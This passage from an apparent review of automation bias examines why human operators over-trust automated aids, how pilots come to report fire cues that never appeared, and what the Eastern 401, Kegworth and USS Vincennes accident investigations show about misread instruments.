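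The second experiment only partly supported the first half of this loop. People who had not seen the aid fail trusted it more over the first three half-hour blocks, but they opened about 92% of the necessary readings on average, with no reliable decline from block to block. A longer run of correct diagnoses also did not make people more likely to accept the wrong one. Six of 44 people accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 after 20. People may have paid less attention to each reading as their trust grew, but a count of readings opened cannot show this. The loop may also take months of daily work to have much effect.

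### When checking less may be reasonable

Some researchers doubt that infrequent checking is a fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's argument from 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the system's design might be at fault instead. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything, and the best way to divide her attention may be to check a reliable system only occasionally. Even if she does this perfectly, she will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she checked too little.

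A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that the automation is wrong, *d* the probability that a check will reveal the mistake, *L* the loss from following wrong advice, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the first Berlin experiment, the aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses. If a check takes 15 seconds and always reveals a mistake, and ordering the wrong repair wastes two minutes, each check saves an average of about 6.3 seconds (120 ÷ 19) but takes 15. Someone who cared only about time would do better to accept every diagnosis. If the risk to the oxygen supply made a wrong repair as bad as losing ten minutes, each check would save the equivalent of about 32 seconds on average, and checking would be worthwhile.

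The same reasoning applies to a fire message, except that checking also delays the response to a real fire. Whether a pilot should check first depends on how often such messages are false, how long it takes to examine the readings, and how much a fire would worsen in that time.

Participants in the Berlin experiments checked less when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Over time they also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while continuing to open nearly all the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this change as an improvement in efficiency.

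The Berlin method partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection. It compares the readings a person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis, rather than inferring complacency from a missed fault. This approach draws on Moray and Inagaki's own work. However, a reading can be necessary for verification without being worth the effort. The Berlin standard assumes that people should verify every diagnosis. This is fair to participants whom the researchers had told to do so, but it does not prove that verifying every diagnosis was the best use of their time.

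*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* estimates how an operator should best divide attention among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated, and compares this with what people did. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored in a more costly way. This suggests that these people were not simply adjusting sensibly to a reliable machine, although the result depends on the costs that the model assigns.

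It also matters whether people put the attention they save to good use. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the aid missed many more unannounced events without tracking the moving target significantly better or finding the task any easier. In Berlin, people with the most automated aid got better at recording carbon dioxide on time as soon as they started using it, so the saved attention was useful there, at least while the aid was right.

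Inattentive checking is harder to justify than infrequent checking. A person who opens every reading without absorbing any of them spends nearly as much time as a careful checker, but her chance of finding a mistake, *d*, is close to zero. She would do better to read the numbers or leave them closed. Some participants may have opened the readings mainly because the researchers had told them to.

### Weak and strong automation bias

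In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. They regard weak automation bias, in which people ignore contrary evidence, as a form of negligence when much is at stake. In strong automation bias, people know about the contrary evidence but follow the automation anyway, because they treat it as a higher authority than the evidence or their own judgment.

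Both definitions require that the contrary evidence was accessible, not just displayed. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise could have recognised the contradiction by making the best use of her mental effort. If the workload or the display's design made this unreasonably difficult, she was not biased. By this standard, a pilot who misses a normal temperature reading while dealing with dozens of other alerts may not have been biased.

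Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. Incorrect advice from the system led to more errors, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. For strong bias, they cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts abandoned their own estimate for a contrary one from the AI. This improved the result in 29 cases and worsened it in 38.

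Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however confident or unsure the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be right to defer to a system that has served her well. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI system rates the applicant as a high risk. The officer knows that the system's data included too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because it is usually accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this decision biased because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

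The loan officer example is convincing, but the pathology results are less so. If the experts had been equally likely to gain or lose by changing their estimates, a split as uneven as 38 to 29 would still be fairly common. Even a good policy of deferring to a reliable system will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. To show that the experts trusted the AI too much, researchers would have to show that the experts could have recognised when its advice was worse than their own judgment.

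The distinction also leaves out the people who interested the Berlin researchers most. In the second experiment, the six people who did not complete their checks fit the definition of weak automation bias, and the one who recalled the contradiction fits that of strong bias. The other four opened the contrary evidence, which rules out weak bias. But if they never took in what it showed, they also did not knowingly put the aid's judgment above it, as strong bias requires.

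## Memory research and rival explanations of the phantom cues

Pilots in the false engine fire experiments reported signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, and three participants in Berlin reported a standard nitrogen flow when the actual flow had been much lower. Their answers don't show how the errors arose. Psychologists have led people to make similar false reports using faint tones, a furnished office and film clips, and have also studied how people misremember their own choices.

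This research suggests four explanations for the pilots' phantom cues. Expecting a fire may have changed what a pilot perceived. She may have missed a reading entirely and later filled the gap from a schema, her stored knowledge of what usually goes together. She may have inferred that the temperature was high and later mistaken the inference for something she saw. Or she may have built the report afterwards to justify shutting the engine down.

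### Expectation and perception

People can learn to expect a sound so strongly that they report hearing it when nothing plays. Psychologists call these reports conditioned hallucinations. Ellson pioneered the method for producing them in the 1940s, according to *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026). An experimenter repeatedly pairs two stimuli, such as a light and a tone, and later presents the light alone.

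Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tried this with 59 people. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had such an illness but heard none, 15 heard voices daily without any diagnosis, and 15 had neither voices nor illness. The researchers first measured the quietest tone each person could detect in white noise. Then, in each of 360 trials, a checkerboard appeared on a screen and participants pressed a button to say whether a tone had come with it, holding the button down longer if they were more confident. Early trials usually included a tone at the limit of the person's hearing. In later trials, the tone was more often fainter or absent.

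All four groups reported some tones that the researchers had not played. People who heard voices in daily life did this more often than the others, whether or not they had a diagnosis. They were also more confident in their false reports, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. The groups answered similarly when the tones were easier to detect.

A person who falsely reports a tone may have heard one or may just have been more willing to say yes. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that signal detection theory can't distinguish these possibilities, so they looked for other evidence. Brain areas that responded to real tones were more active when people falsely reported a tone than when they correctly reported none. This would be expected if they had heard something, but imagining a sound can also activate hearing areas.

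The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to the answers. The first part describes what a person believes she heard, and the second describes how she turns that belief into a button press. In the first part, *ν* is the weight of her expectation relative to the sound. At *ν* = 1 the two count equally, and above 1 the expectation counts for more. People who heard voices had higher values of *ν*, while the second part did not differ between groups. This supports a difference in perception rather than in how people answer, provided that the model separates the two correctly.

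Other experimenters have had mixed success. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one study in which up to 95% of participants had at least one conditioned hallucination, and an early one in which Kelly paired tones with colours and found none. Howells obtained more false reports with a similar procedure, after telling participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colours accurately. Fry and colleagues note that this pressure may have changed what people saw or only what they were willing to report. More recently, *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) reports that, across several samples, people more prone to hallucinations consistently relied more on expectations learned during the task. It also cites studies that point instead to a general readiness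 to hear speech in noise.

Simulator sessions train pilots in a similar way if the fire message usually comes with lights, a bell and abnormal engine readings. The message alone could then lead them to expect the rest. But Powers and colleagues used tones at or below the limit of hearing, whereas an exhaust temperature is a legible number. None of these experiments shows people reading a clear, normal value as a high one. Altered perception is more plausible for a whiff of smoke, a faint sound or a light at the edge of vision.

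### Filling a gap from a schema

A pilot could also report a high temperature without having perceived any temperature. In 1981 Brewer and Treyens asked people to wait in what looked like a graduate student's office. After 35 seconds they took each person to another room and, without having warned them about a memory test, asked what had been in the office. Nine of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered listed books, although the office had contained none.

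Most academic offices contain books, so a person who remembers the desk and the chair can easily add books to the memory. Lew and Howe describe a wider pattern in this research, in which people are more likely to falsely recall items that fit a schema and better at remembering items irrelevant to it. One reason may be that people reason about their own memories. Someone who has no memory of a skeleton in the office can conclude that there wasn't one, because she would have remembered it, but she can't rule out books the same way.

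If the pilots' phantom cues came from a schema, they should have been ordinary signs of an engine fire, and apparently they were, since accounts of the experiment refer to "expected cues". The researchers had also reminded the pilots of five indicators before the flights, which would have made those indicators easy to supply later. Even a weak tendency to add indicators could produce the 67% result. An independent 20% chance of adding each of the five would be enough, and 30% of people in the office study recalled books that weren't there.

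The comparison is limited because people in the office study had no decision to explain and no reason to think the books mattered, whereas a pilot deciding whether her engine is on fire would care about its temperature. She could still fill a gap in her memory the same way if she never looked at the gauge, looked without taking it in, or saw it and immediately forgot it, as the theory of inattentional amnesia proposes.

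Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) argue that people who recalled books in the office were wrong only because the experimenters had arranged a room unlike the offices people normally see. False-memory experiments are good evidence of what memory does when expected objects are missing, but they leave out the many occasions when the same process gives the right answer. The false engine fire was a similarly unusual setup, with an alert on the screen but none of the signs that should have accompanied it.

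### A sensible guess after a false alert

A good rule for remembering fires could produce phantom cues. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a warning light comes on in 95% of real engine fires. A pilot who is sure she has just had a fire, and who remembers nothing about the light, should put the odds that it was lit at 19 to 1.

Suppose she does have a faint memory of the panel, of a kind that is five times as likely to arise if the light was unlit as if it was lit. Bayes' rule says that she should multiply the odds by one-fifth:

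Odds that the light was lit = 19 × 1/5 = 3.8 to 1

That is a probability of 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or about 79%. She should therefore answer that the light was lit, even though what little she remembers suggests it was not.

This answer would work well for her over many real fires. The table covers 1,000 real fires and 1,000 false alerts. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the light stays off in every false alert and that the faint memory arises in half of the events with the light off and a tenth of those with the light on, which keeps the ratio at five to one.

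| | Events | Pilots with the faint memory | Right to answer "lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire, light on | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Real fire, light off | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| False alert, light off | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

After the real fires, 120 pilots have the faint memory, and 95 of them are right to say the light came on. After the false alerts, 500 pilots have the same memory, and if they reason the same way, all 500 report a light that never came on.

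They wrongly treat the fire as certain. If one fire message in ten is false, the light comes on with only 85.5% of messages, or odds of about 5.9 to 1. The faint memory reduces these odds to about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%, so the pilot should say she doesn't know. If half of all messages are false, the probability falls to 15%, and she should answer that the light was off.

A light remembered in this way also can't support the decision to shut down the engine. Because the pilot believed there was a fire, she concluded that the light was on. If she then cites the light as evidence of fire, she is counting the fire message twice.

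Nobody has shown that pilots combine memory and expectation in these proportions. But the example shows that a phantom cue is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty or even of an unusually poor memory.

### Inferences mistaken for observations

A pilot might also draw the conclusion during the flight, thinking "it's on fire, so the temperature must be high", and later remember the high temperature but not that she had only inferred it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) provides the standard framework for such errors. People seldom store a memory's source along with the memory, so they have to judge the source from the memory's qualities. A memory of something seen usually has more colour, detail and setting, while a memory of something inferred may include some trace of the reasoning. People can mistake an inference for something they saw if the memory is vivid or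 if they don't examine it closely. An experienced pilot can probably picture a high exhaust temperature clearly because she has seen it in training.

*Event completion* (Strickland and Keil, 2011) showed how quickly people can come to report something they have only inferred. Fifty-eight adults watched videos of about 30 seconds in which someone launched an object, for example by kicking a ball. The researchers cut the moment of contact, just over a third of a second, from half of the videos. One group then saw the ball fly away, another saw irrelevant footage such as a person walking, and another saw the segments in a scrambled order. Everyone was then shown still pictures and said which had appeared in the video. A second experiment repeated the test with 58 people and new videos.

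| What followed the missing moment | Said they saw the contact, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The ball flew away | 74% | 55% |
| Irrelevant footage | 51% | 28% |
| Segments in scrambled order | 47% | 27% |

The groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted other pictures that were not in the video, so watching the ball fly away did not simply make people more likely to say yes to any picture. False reports were especially common, at around 80%, when the contact picture came first, only a second after the video ended.

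But about half of the people in the first experiment's other two groups also reported the contact. The implied kick raised the rate of false reports by roughly 25 percentage points and can't explain the rest. Discover's *The Mind Is Faster Than the Eye* describes a study in which Hannigan and Reinitz showed 48 students slides of everyday scenes, such as a shopper passing a pile of fallen oranges. Two days later, 68% remembered a picture that explained the event, a woman pulling an orange from the bottom of the stack, even though it had not been in the original series. The article gives no rate for pictures that didn't explain an event, so the 68% has no baseline for comparison.

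Inattention does not seem to be necessary for these errors. In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) told people that half of the football clips they would see lacked a moment of ball contact and asked them to watch for it. People were still more likely to report seeing a missing contact when the next scene fitted it. Because the later scene affected their answers, they must have inferred the contact backwards to some extent, and cannot just have confused a prediction with what they saw. *How does it end?* (2024) nevertheless treats the relative importance of prediction and backward inference as not fully settled.

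A viewer who sees a ball fly off and infers that a foot touched it is nearly always right, because the ball couldn't have moved that way otherwise. An engine fire, however, can burn without raising the exhaust temperature, at least at first. A pilot who remembers a temperature rise that never appeared would be filling in a likely symptom, which is closer to remembering books that weren't in an office than to remembering a kick that wasn't shown.

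But instrument readings after the shutdown could still mislead a pilot. When a pilot cuts off the fuel, the engine slows, its temperature changes and its oil pressure falls, and these changes can resemble signs of damage. If the simulator reproduced them, some pilots may have actually seen abnormal readings after the shutdown and later remembered them as coming before it. This could explain a report of low oil pressure or falling engine speed, but it is unlikely to explain a report of a fire bell.

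### Reports that justify a decision

Pilots gave their false reports while explaining why they had shut the engine down. In their 2010 review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey preferred the explanation that pilots were justifying the decision in hindsight. Mosier also writes that the pilots used the cues to justify what they had done, but attributes the recollection itself to expectation.

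People tend to remember their past choices favorably. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had people choose between two options and later asked them which option each feature had belonged to. Participants attributed more positive features to the option they had chosen, both correctly and incorrectly. Sometimes they also attributed more negative features to the rejected one. Mather and colleagues suggest this may spare people some regret.

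At least part of the bias must arise when people remember a choice. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather "reminded" some participants that they had chosen an option they had in fact rejected. Memory then favoured the option that participants believed they had chosen. Paying more attention to the good features of the option they were about to pick can't explain this result, because the false reminder came after the choice.

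Johansson and colleagues found in 2005 that people will also explain a choice they never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and a generous count that included later suspicions reached only 26%. Many who missed the swap gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

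Their result is good evidence that people can sincerely explain a decision with reasons that had nothing to do with it, but it is weaker evidence about phantom cues. A participant who praised the earrings in the swapped photograph was looking at real earrings, so her error was about why she had chosen, whereas the pilots were wrong about what had been on the display. The studies of remembered options are a closer match, but a feature that people remember as belonging to the wrong option was at least part of the original choice, while the phantom cues had not appeared anywhere.

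The pilots had something to justify, because their decision fell short of the standard they set in their general answers about diagnosing a fire. If they gave those answers before describing the decision, reporting another cue would have removed the inconsistency. Asking the questions in both orders would show whether the order affected what pilots reported.

On the other hand, a pilot who had followed her training already had a good excuse. The one-third of pilots who reported no false cue may have felt less need to defend the same decision. Mosier reports that pilots who felt more personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but does not say whether they also reported more or fewer phantom cues. If false reports are attempts at justification, the pilots who felt most accountable might be expected to make more of them.

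"Justification" can mean that a pilot knowingly adds a detail to satisfy the interviewer, or that she sincerely remembers it because it makes sense of what she did. Only the second is a phantom memory. An experimenter could discourage deliberate excuses by promising confidentiality and paying for accurate answers.

### Mosier's account of false coherence

Mosier's account rests on the work of the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who distinguished correspondence, the accuracy of a judgment about the world, from coherence, the logical consistency of its parts. He also placed thinking on a continuum from intuition, which reaches an answer without deliberate steps, to analysis, which proceeds by steps that a person could defend. In Mosier's view, checking that electronic displays are consistent requires analysis, but designers often present the data as pictures, which encourage intuition.

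A pilot who has seen thousands of consistent panels may, because of that experience, see what she expects instead of what is there, which Mosier calls false coherence. Mosier illustrates this with phantom memory, applying Hammond's remark about "our intuitive predilection for the perception of coherence" to pilots who remembered signs of fire that would have made the evidence consistent.

Mosier's account is rather broad. A preference for a consistent picture could affect what a pilot perceives, what she infers or how she fills a gap afterwards, and the account does not specify which. Phantom memory cannot count as independent support for false coherence, because it is the example that the idea is meant to explain. The claim about experience is easier to test. If it is right, veteran pilots should report more phantom cues than novices who know the same list of fire indications. However, a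 general effect of schemas would produce much the same result, since veterans also have stronger schemas.

Another of Mosier's studies suggests that pilots often notice contradictions rather than automatically explaining them away. In 2007 Mosier, Sethi and colleagues gave pilots problems to diagnose, some with conflicting information. Pilots who faced a conflict generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. False coherence may therefore be more likely when pilots feel rushed, as they well might after a fire message.

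### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations make different predictions about where a pilot looked, what she would say if someone stopped the simulator before she acted, how sure she would be, and what pilots who left the engine running would report. The table uses a falsely remembered high temperature as an example.

| Explanation | Eye movements | Recall before the shutdown | Confidence | Pilots who left the engine running |
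|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation altered perception | Looked at the gauge | Already "high" | About as high as for real cues | Some report "high", if they expected a fire at first |
| A schema filled a gap | Brief looks or none | "Don't know", or a guess | Low, at least at first | Report "high" only if they still think there was a fire |
| An inference seemed like an observation | Need not have looked | "It must be high" | Grows as the reasoning fades | Some report "high", if they had drawn the same inference |
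| The report justified the action | No particular pattern | Correct, or "don't know" | High when defending the decision | No false signs of fire, but perhaps false signs of a healthy engine |

Eye tracking could largely rule out a misreading if the pilot never looked at the gauge, but a direct look would leave all four explanations open. Confidence is a poor guide by itself, because someone who mistakes an inference for an observation may be as sure as someone who misheard a tone. A false answer could be an inference even when the pilot is questioned promptly, since Strickland and Keil's participants often reported the missing kick even when its picture appeared only about a second after the video ended.

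The most useful comparison would probably be with people who watched the same events but did not make the decision. A pilot could see the false fire message while another pilot, or the automation, shut the engine down. If these observers reported as many phantom cues as the pilots who acted, a need to justify one's own decision could not be the main cause. If they reported far fewer, that explanation would be much stronger, although the pilots who acted would also have been busier and might have taken in less of the panel.

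In another test, suggested by Henkel and Mather's false reminders, experimenters could tell half of the pilots before any questioning that the message had been false. Pilots who fill gaps from a schema would then have no reason to add signs of fire, so their phantom cues should mostly disappear. A pilot who had misperceived a light, or who had already stored an inference as something seen, should still report it, perhaps with less confidence. If phantom cues come from justification, they could become more or less common, since a pilot who learns that there was no fire might have more to justify.

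The published accounts of the false engine fire experiments describe none of these comparisons. The Berlin researchers came closer with their immediate questionnaire, but participants answered it after accepting or rejecting the diagnosis, so it could not show what they would have said about the nitrogen flow just before deciding.

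## Accident investigations, incident reports and pilot surveys

Accident investigators can compare what a crew said and did with what the instruments showed, much as the Berlin researchers compared participants' answers with a log of clicks. A flight data recorder stores readings such as altitude and engine speed, and a cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. Unlike volunteers in a simulator, these crews were in real danger and had no reason to expect a test. But neither recorder shows where a pilot looked, and survivors usually give their accounts after learning how the flight ended.

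### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down failed to come on. Both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot. The first officer removed the light's lens and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him, and the second officer climbed down into a bay below the cockpit to check the landing gear by eye. Meanwhile the aircraft descended into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people aboard died, including both pilots.

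The table follows the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | The aircraft begins to sink and loses 100 feet, which the crew takes about 30 seconds to recognise |
| 2 min 40 s | Power falls on two of the three engines, and a longer descent begins |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime sounds because the aircraft is 250 feet below its selected altitude; nobody comments |
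| 32 s | A controller, whose radar display has just shown 900 feet, asks how things are going |
| 28 s | The crew asks to turn back towards the airport |
| 7 s | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 5 s | He asks, "We're still at two thousand, right?" |

The autopilot had probably been holding the altitude, but a push of 15 to 20 pounds on the control wheel could cancel altitude hold and leave the rest of the autopilot engaged. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the wheel by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer. The only normal signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the annunciators. The NTSB found that the autopilot was still on, in a mode that did not hold altitude, so the crew missed a mode change as well as a descent. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, who later studied distraction in the cockpit,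 instead summarise the accident by saying that someone had bumped off the autopilot.

The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments, but the pilots apparently checked some of them. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had deliberately reduced power because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted, and had probably consulted only the airspeed indicators. The autopilot was no longer holding altitude, so reducing power contributed to the descent. If this reconstruction is right, a pilot read one instrument correctly and either didn't look at the altimeter or didn't take in what it showed. The aircraft lost its last 1,750 feet in a little over a minute and a half, so for most of that time the altimeter would have shown it many hundreds of feet below its intended altitude.

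The panel on which the crew selected a new heading for the turn back also showed 2,000 feet, the altitude they had selected. A pilot who glanced at this number could have mistaken it for the aircraft's actual altitude and been reassured, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the chime, but the recording shows only that it sounded and that nobody mentioned it or corrected the altitude. The pilots may have heard it without paying attention to it. The first officer's last question is also ambiguous. He had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but he may have been looking at an altimeter he didn't believe, or he may have felt a movement and not yet looked.

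The controller's error is clearer because he could explain it. He saw the reading of 900 feet but discounted it because he knew his equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for a few sweeps of the radar. When the crew calmly asked to turn back, he assumed they were safe. He testified that he had called them because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace, whereas the NTSB treated the call as a response to the low reading, so there is some doubt about what he was thinking.

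### British Midland Flight 92

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on a flight from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine surged, the aircraft shuddered and a smell of burning reached the cockpit, but no fire warning sounded. The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer answered. The commander told him to throttle it back, and about two minutes after the trouble began they shut the right engine down. The damaged left engine kept running until the aircraft was 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near the village of Kegworth, and 47 people died.

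Both pilots survived, so Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, could compare their accounts with the recordings.

| | Recorded during the flight | What the pilots said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engine readings | Left engine fluctuated for about 22 seconds; right engine was steady | The commander saw no clear sign of the source; the first officer could not recall what he had seen |
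| Shuddering and vibration | Shuddering stopped within two seconds of closing the right throttle; left engine's vibration reading stayed at maximum for about three minutes | The commander remembered no vibration after the right throttle closed |
| Smoke and smell | After throttling back, the first officer said, "We've still got the smoke" | The commander remembered less smoke and smell after throttling back, and none after the shutdown; the first officer remembered only a smell |

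The commander's memory of the vibration was partly right. The shuddering came from surges in the left engine, which stopped when the crew closed the right throttle. Trimble thought this was most likely because the crew had just disconnected the autothrottle, which allowed the left engine to recover. The left engine kept vibrating, and many passengers could feel it. The recording doesn't show whether this vibration also weakened, because the scale stopped at five units. The true level could have been much higher, so even a large drop could have left the reading at maximum.

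The pilots had some reason to think they had chosen correctly. Suppose they initially thought either engine was equally likely to be at fault, and that shuddering from the left engine had only a 5% chance (an invented figure) of stopping just as they closed the right throttle. If the right engine were at fault, closing its throttle would almost certainly stop the shuddering. The odds in favour of the right engine would then be about 1 to 0.05, or 20 to 1. This reasoning is sound within its limits, but it omits the engine readings, which indicated the left engine. It also treats the throttle closing and the end of shuddering from the left engine as unrelated, when the crew's action on the autothrottle probably linked them.

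Why the first officer chose the right engine is still unknown. He may have looked during about six seconds when the left engine's readings were fairly stable, or he may have found the display hard to read. The vibration gauge was small, and its pointer was a short bar of light next to a brighter number of the same colour. In tests after the accident, the gauge reached its maximum within two seconds of a simulated blade failure, so the display was almost certainly showing the problem when he chose. In a survey by the investigators, 64% of British Midland's pilots and 39% of other airlines' pilots thought this type of display was not effective at drawing attention to rapid changes. However, the survey followed a well-known accident, and most of the pilots had little experience of the new displays.

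The commander said he suspected the right engine because he thought that the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin and that most of the cabin's air came from that engine. Trimble doubted that this had influenced him much. The left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air, the fumes were in the cockpit, and the commander did not learn until later that there had been smoke in the cabin. Trimble thought it more likely that the commander had accepted the first officer's answer. If so, the commander may have sincerely explained his decision with reasoning that played little part in it, as people did in the choice blindness experiment.

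However, neither pilot is known to have reported a false engine reading. About seven minutes after the trouble began, the commander asked aloud what indications they had actually had. He mentioned rapid vibrations and smoke, both of which were real, before a radio call interrupted him. This was close to an immediate recall test, and he did not add a high temperature or any other instrument reading to support the shutdown. He might have added one if he had not been interrupted, but the confirmation that misled this crew came from a real change in the aircraft, not a phantom cue.

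Three cabin attendants and many passengers had also seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that the trouble was in the right engine, many of these passengers were puzzled, but nobody told the pilots. The three attendants later said that they had not heard him mention the right engine, possibly because they were too busy to listen closely. The pilots' error therefore went uncorrected partly because other people missed a word or assumed that the pilots knew better.

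### USS Vincennes

Crew in the control room of the warship USS Vincennes misjudged an aircraft's altitude. Although this did not happen in a cockpit, their error resembles phantom memory more closely than either airline accident does, because they reported a threatening movement that the ship's recordings contradict.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and warplanes. Within a few minutes, the crew had identified the Airbus as an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. They had relied largely on a military type of transponder signal, which the airliner was not sending. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up the signal from another aircraft at or near the airfield.

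Fogarty (1988) found in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* that the ship's captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who relayed such information, began to report that the airliner was descending. The first of these reports came 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. The airliner was actually climbing and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's account, though perhaps not independently.

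The investigators attributed the error to "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator believed a fighter was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The idea is close to Mosier's false coherence and similarly vague about when the error occurs. The coordinator could have misread a number, misremembered the previous number when he compared the two, or inferred a descent without looking.

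Poor display design could explain the error without any distortion. The airliner's altitude was rising while its distance from the ship was falling, so an operator who read the distance by mistake would have seen the numbers go down. Even an operator who read the right number had to compare it with earlier ones to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's findings and recommended investigating the use of a large display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

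Later analysts suggested that the crew had confused two aircraft. The ship's system first assigned the airliner one track number, then replaced it with another that a nearby ship was using. The old number went to a distant US military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the military aircraft's descent.

These explanations account differently for the three people who agreed with the coordinator. If all of them had used the old track number, they could have made the same mistake independently. If each had distorted the data, they would have been less likely to do so in the same way, unless they shared an expectation or had heard the coordinator's report. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know which track number each person had entered and what appeared on each screen.

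The pilots in the false engine fire experiments reported phantom cues only after shutting down the engine. On the Vincennes, according to the coordinator's testimony, at least one mistaken report of a descent came before the order to fire. A need to justify the decision to fire therefore can't explain the first report, although it could have influenced what people later told investigators. The sailors also had to follow a changing number for one aircraft among many, whereas the pilots could have checked steady readings on their own panel.

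The first public account also included the operators' error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and was outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly, and inside the corridor. All three errors made the airliner seem more like an attacker. They can't be counted as three separate cases of distorted perception, though, because they could have come from the same few people and their reports.

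Crowe judged that the mistaken report of a descent probably did not determine the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. He may have been right, but he was also defending a captain and a navy whose version of events he had given to the public. The planned remedies reflected both technical and psychological explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the navy would modify the displays and give the operators psychological tests.

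### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This hindsight bias affects accident investigations too, because investigators know from the start which instrument reading mattered.

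Trimble concluded that if the Kegworth pilots had taken more time, they should have seen that the left engine was behaving erratically. This is probably right, because that engine's vibration gauge stayed at maximum for about three minutes. But the investigators could replay the data, knew which engine had failed and didn't have to fly the aircraft. A fairer test would show the same displays to pilots who didn't know which engine had failed. They would have 19 seconds, the time between the first vibration and the commander's order to throttle back, but would not experience the noise, smell or fear of the real flight.

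Hindsight can also bias survivors' memories. The Kegworth commander already knew that he had shut down the wrong engine when he explained his choice to investigators. He could have remembered the evidence as less clear than it had seemed at the time, since that would make his mistake easier to understand. The first officer could not recall what he saw, perhaps because he never took in the readings, because he forgot them, or because his injuries or the shock of the crash affected his memory.

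Accident files also leave out the flights on which crews faced the same problem and handled it correctly, along with most errors that a crew noticed in time. Without a count of these flights, investigators cannot calculate how often crews miss a descent or shut down the wrong engine. Five similar accidents could result from a common error that is usually harmless or from a rare one that is usually fatal.

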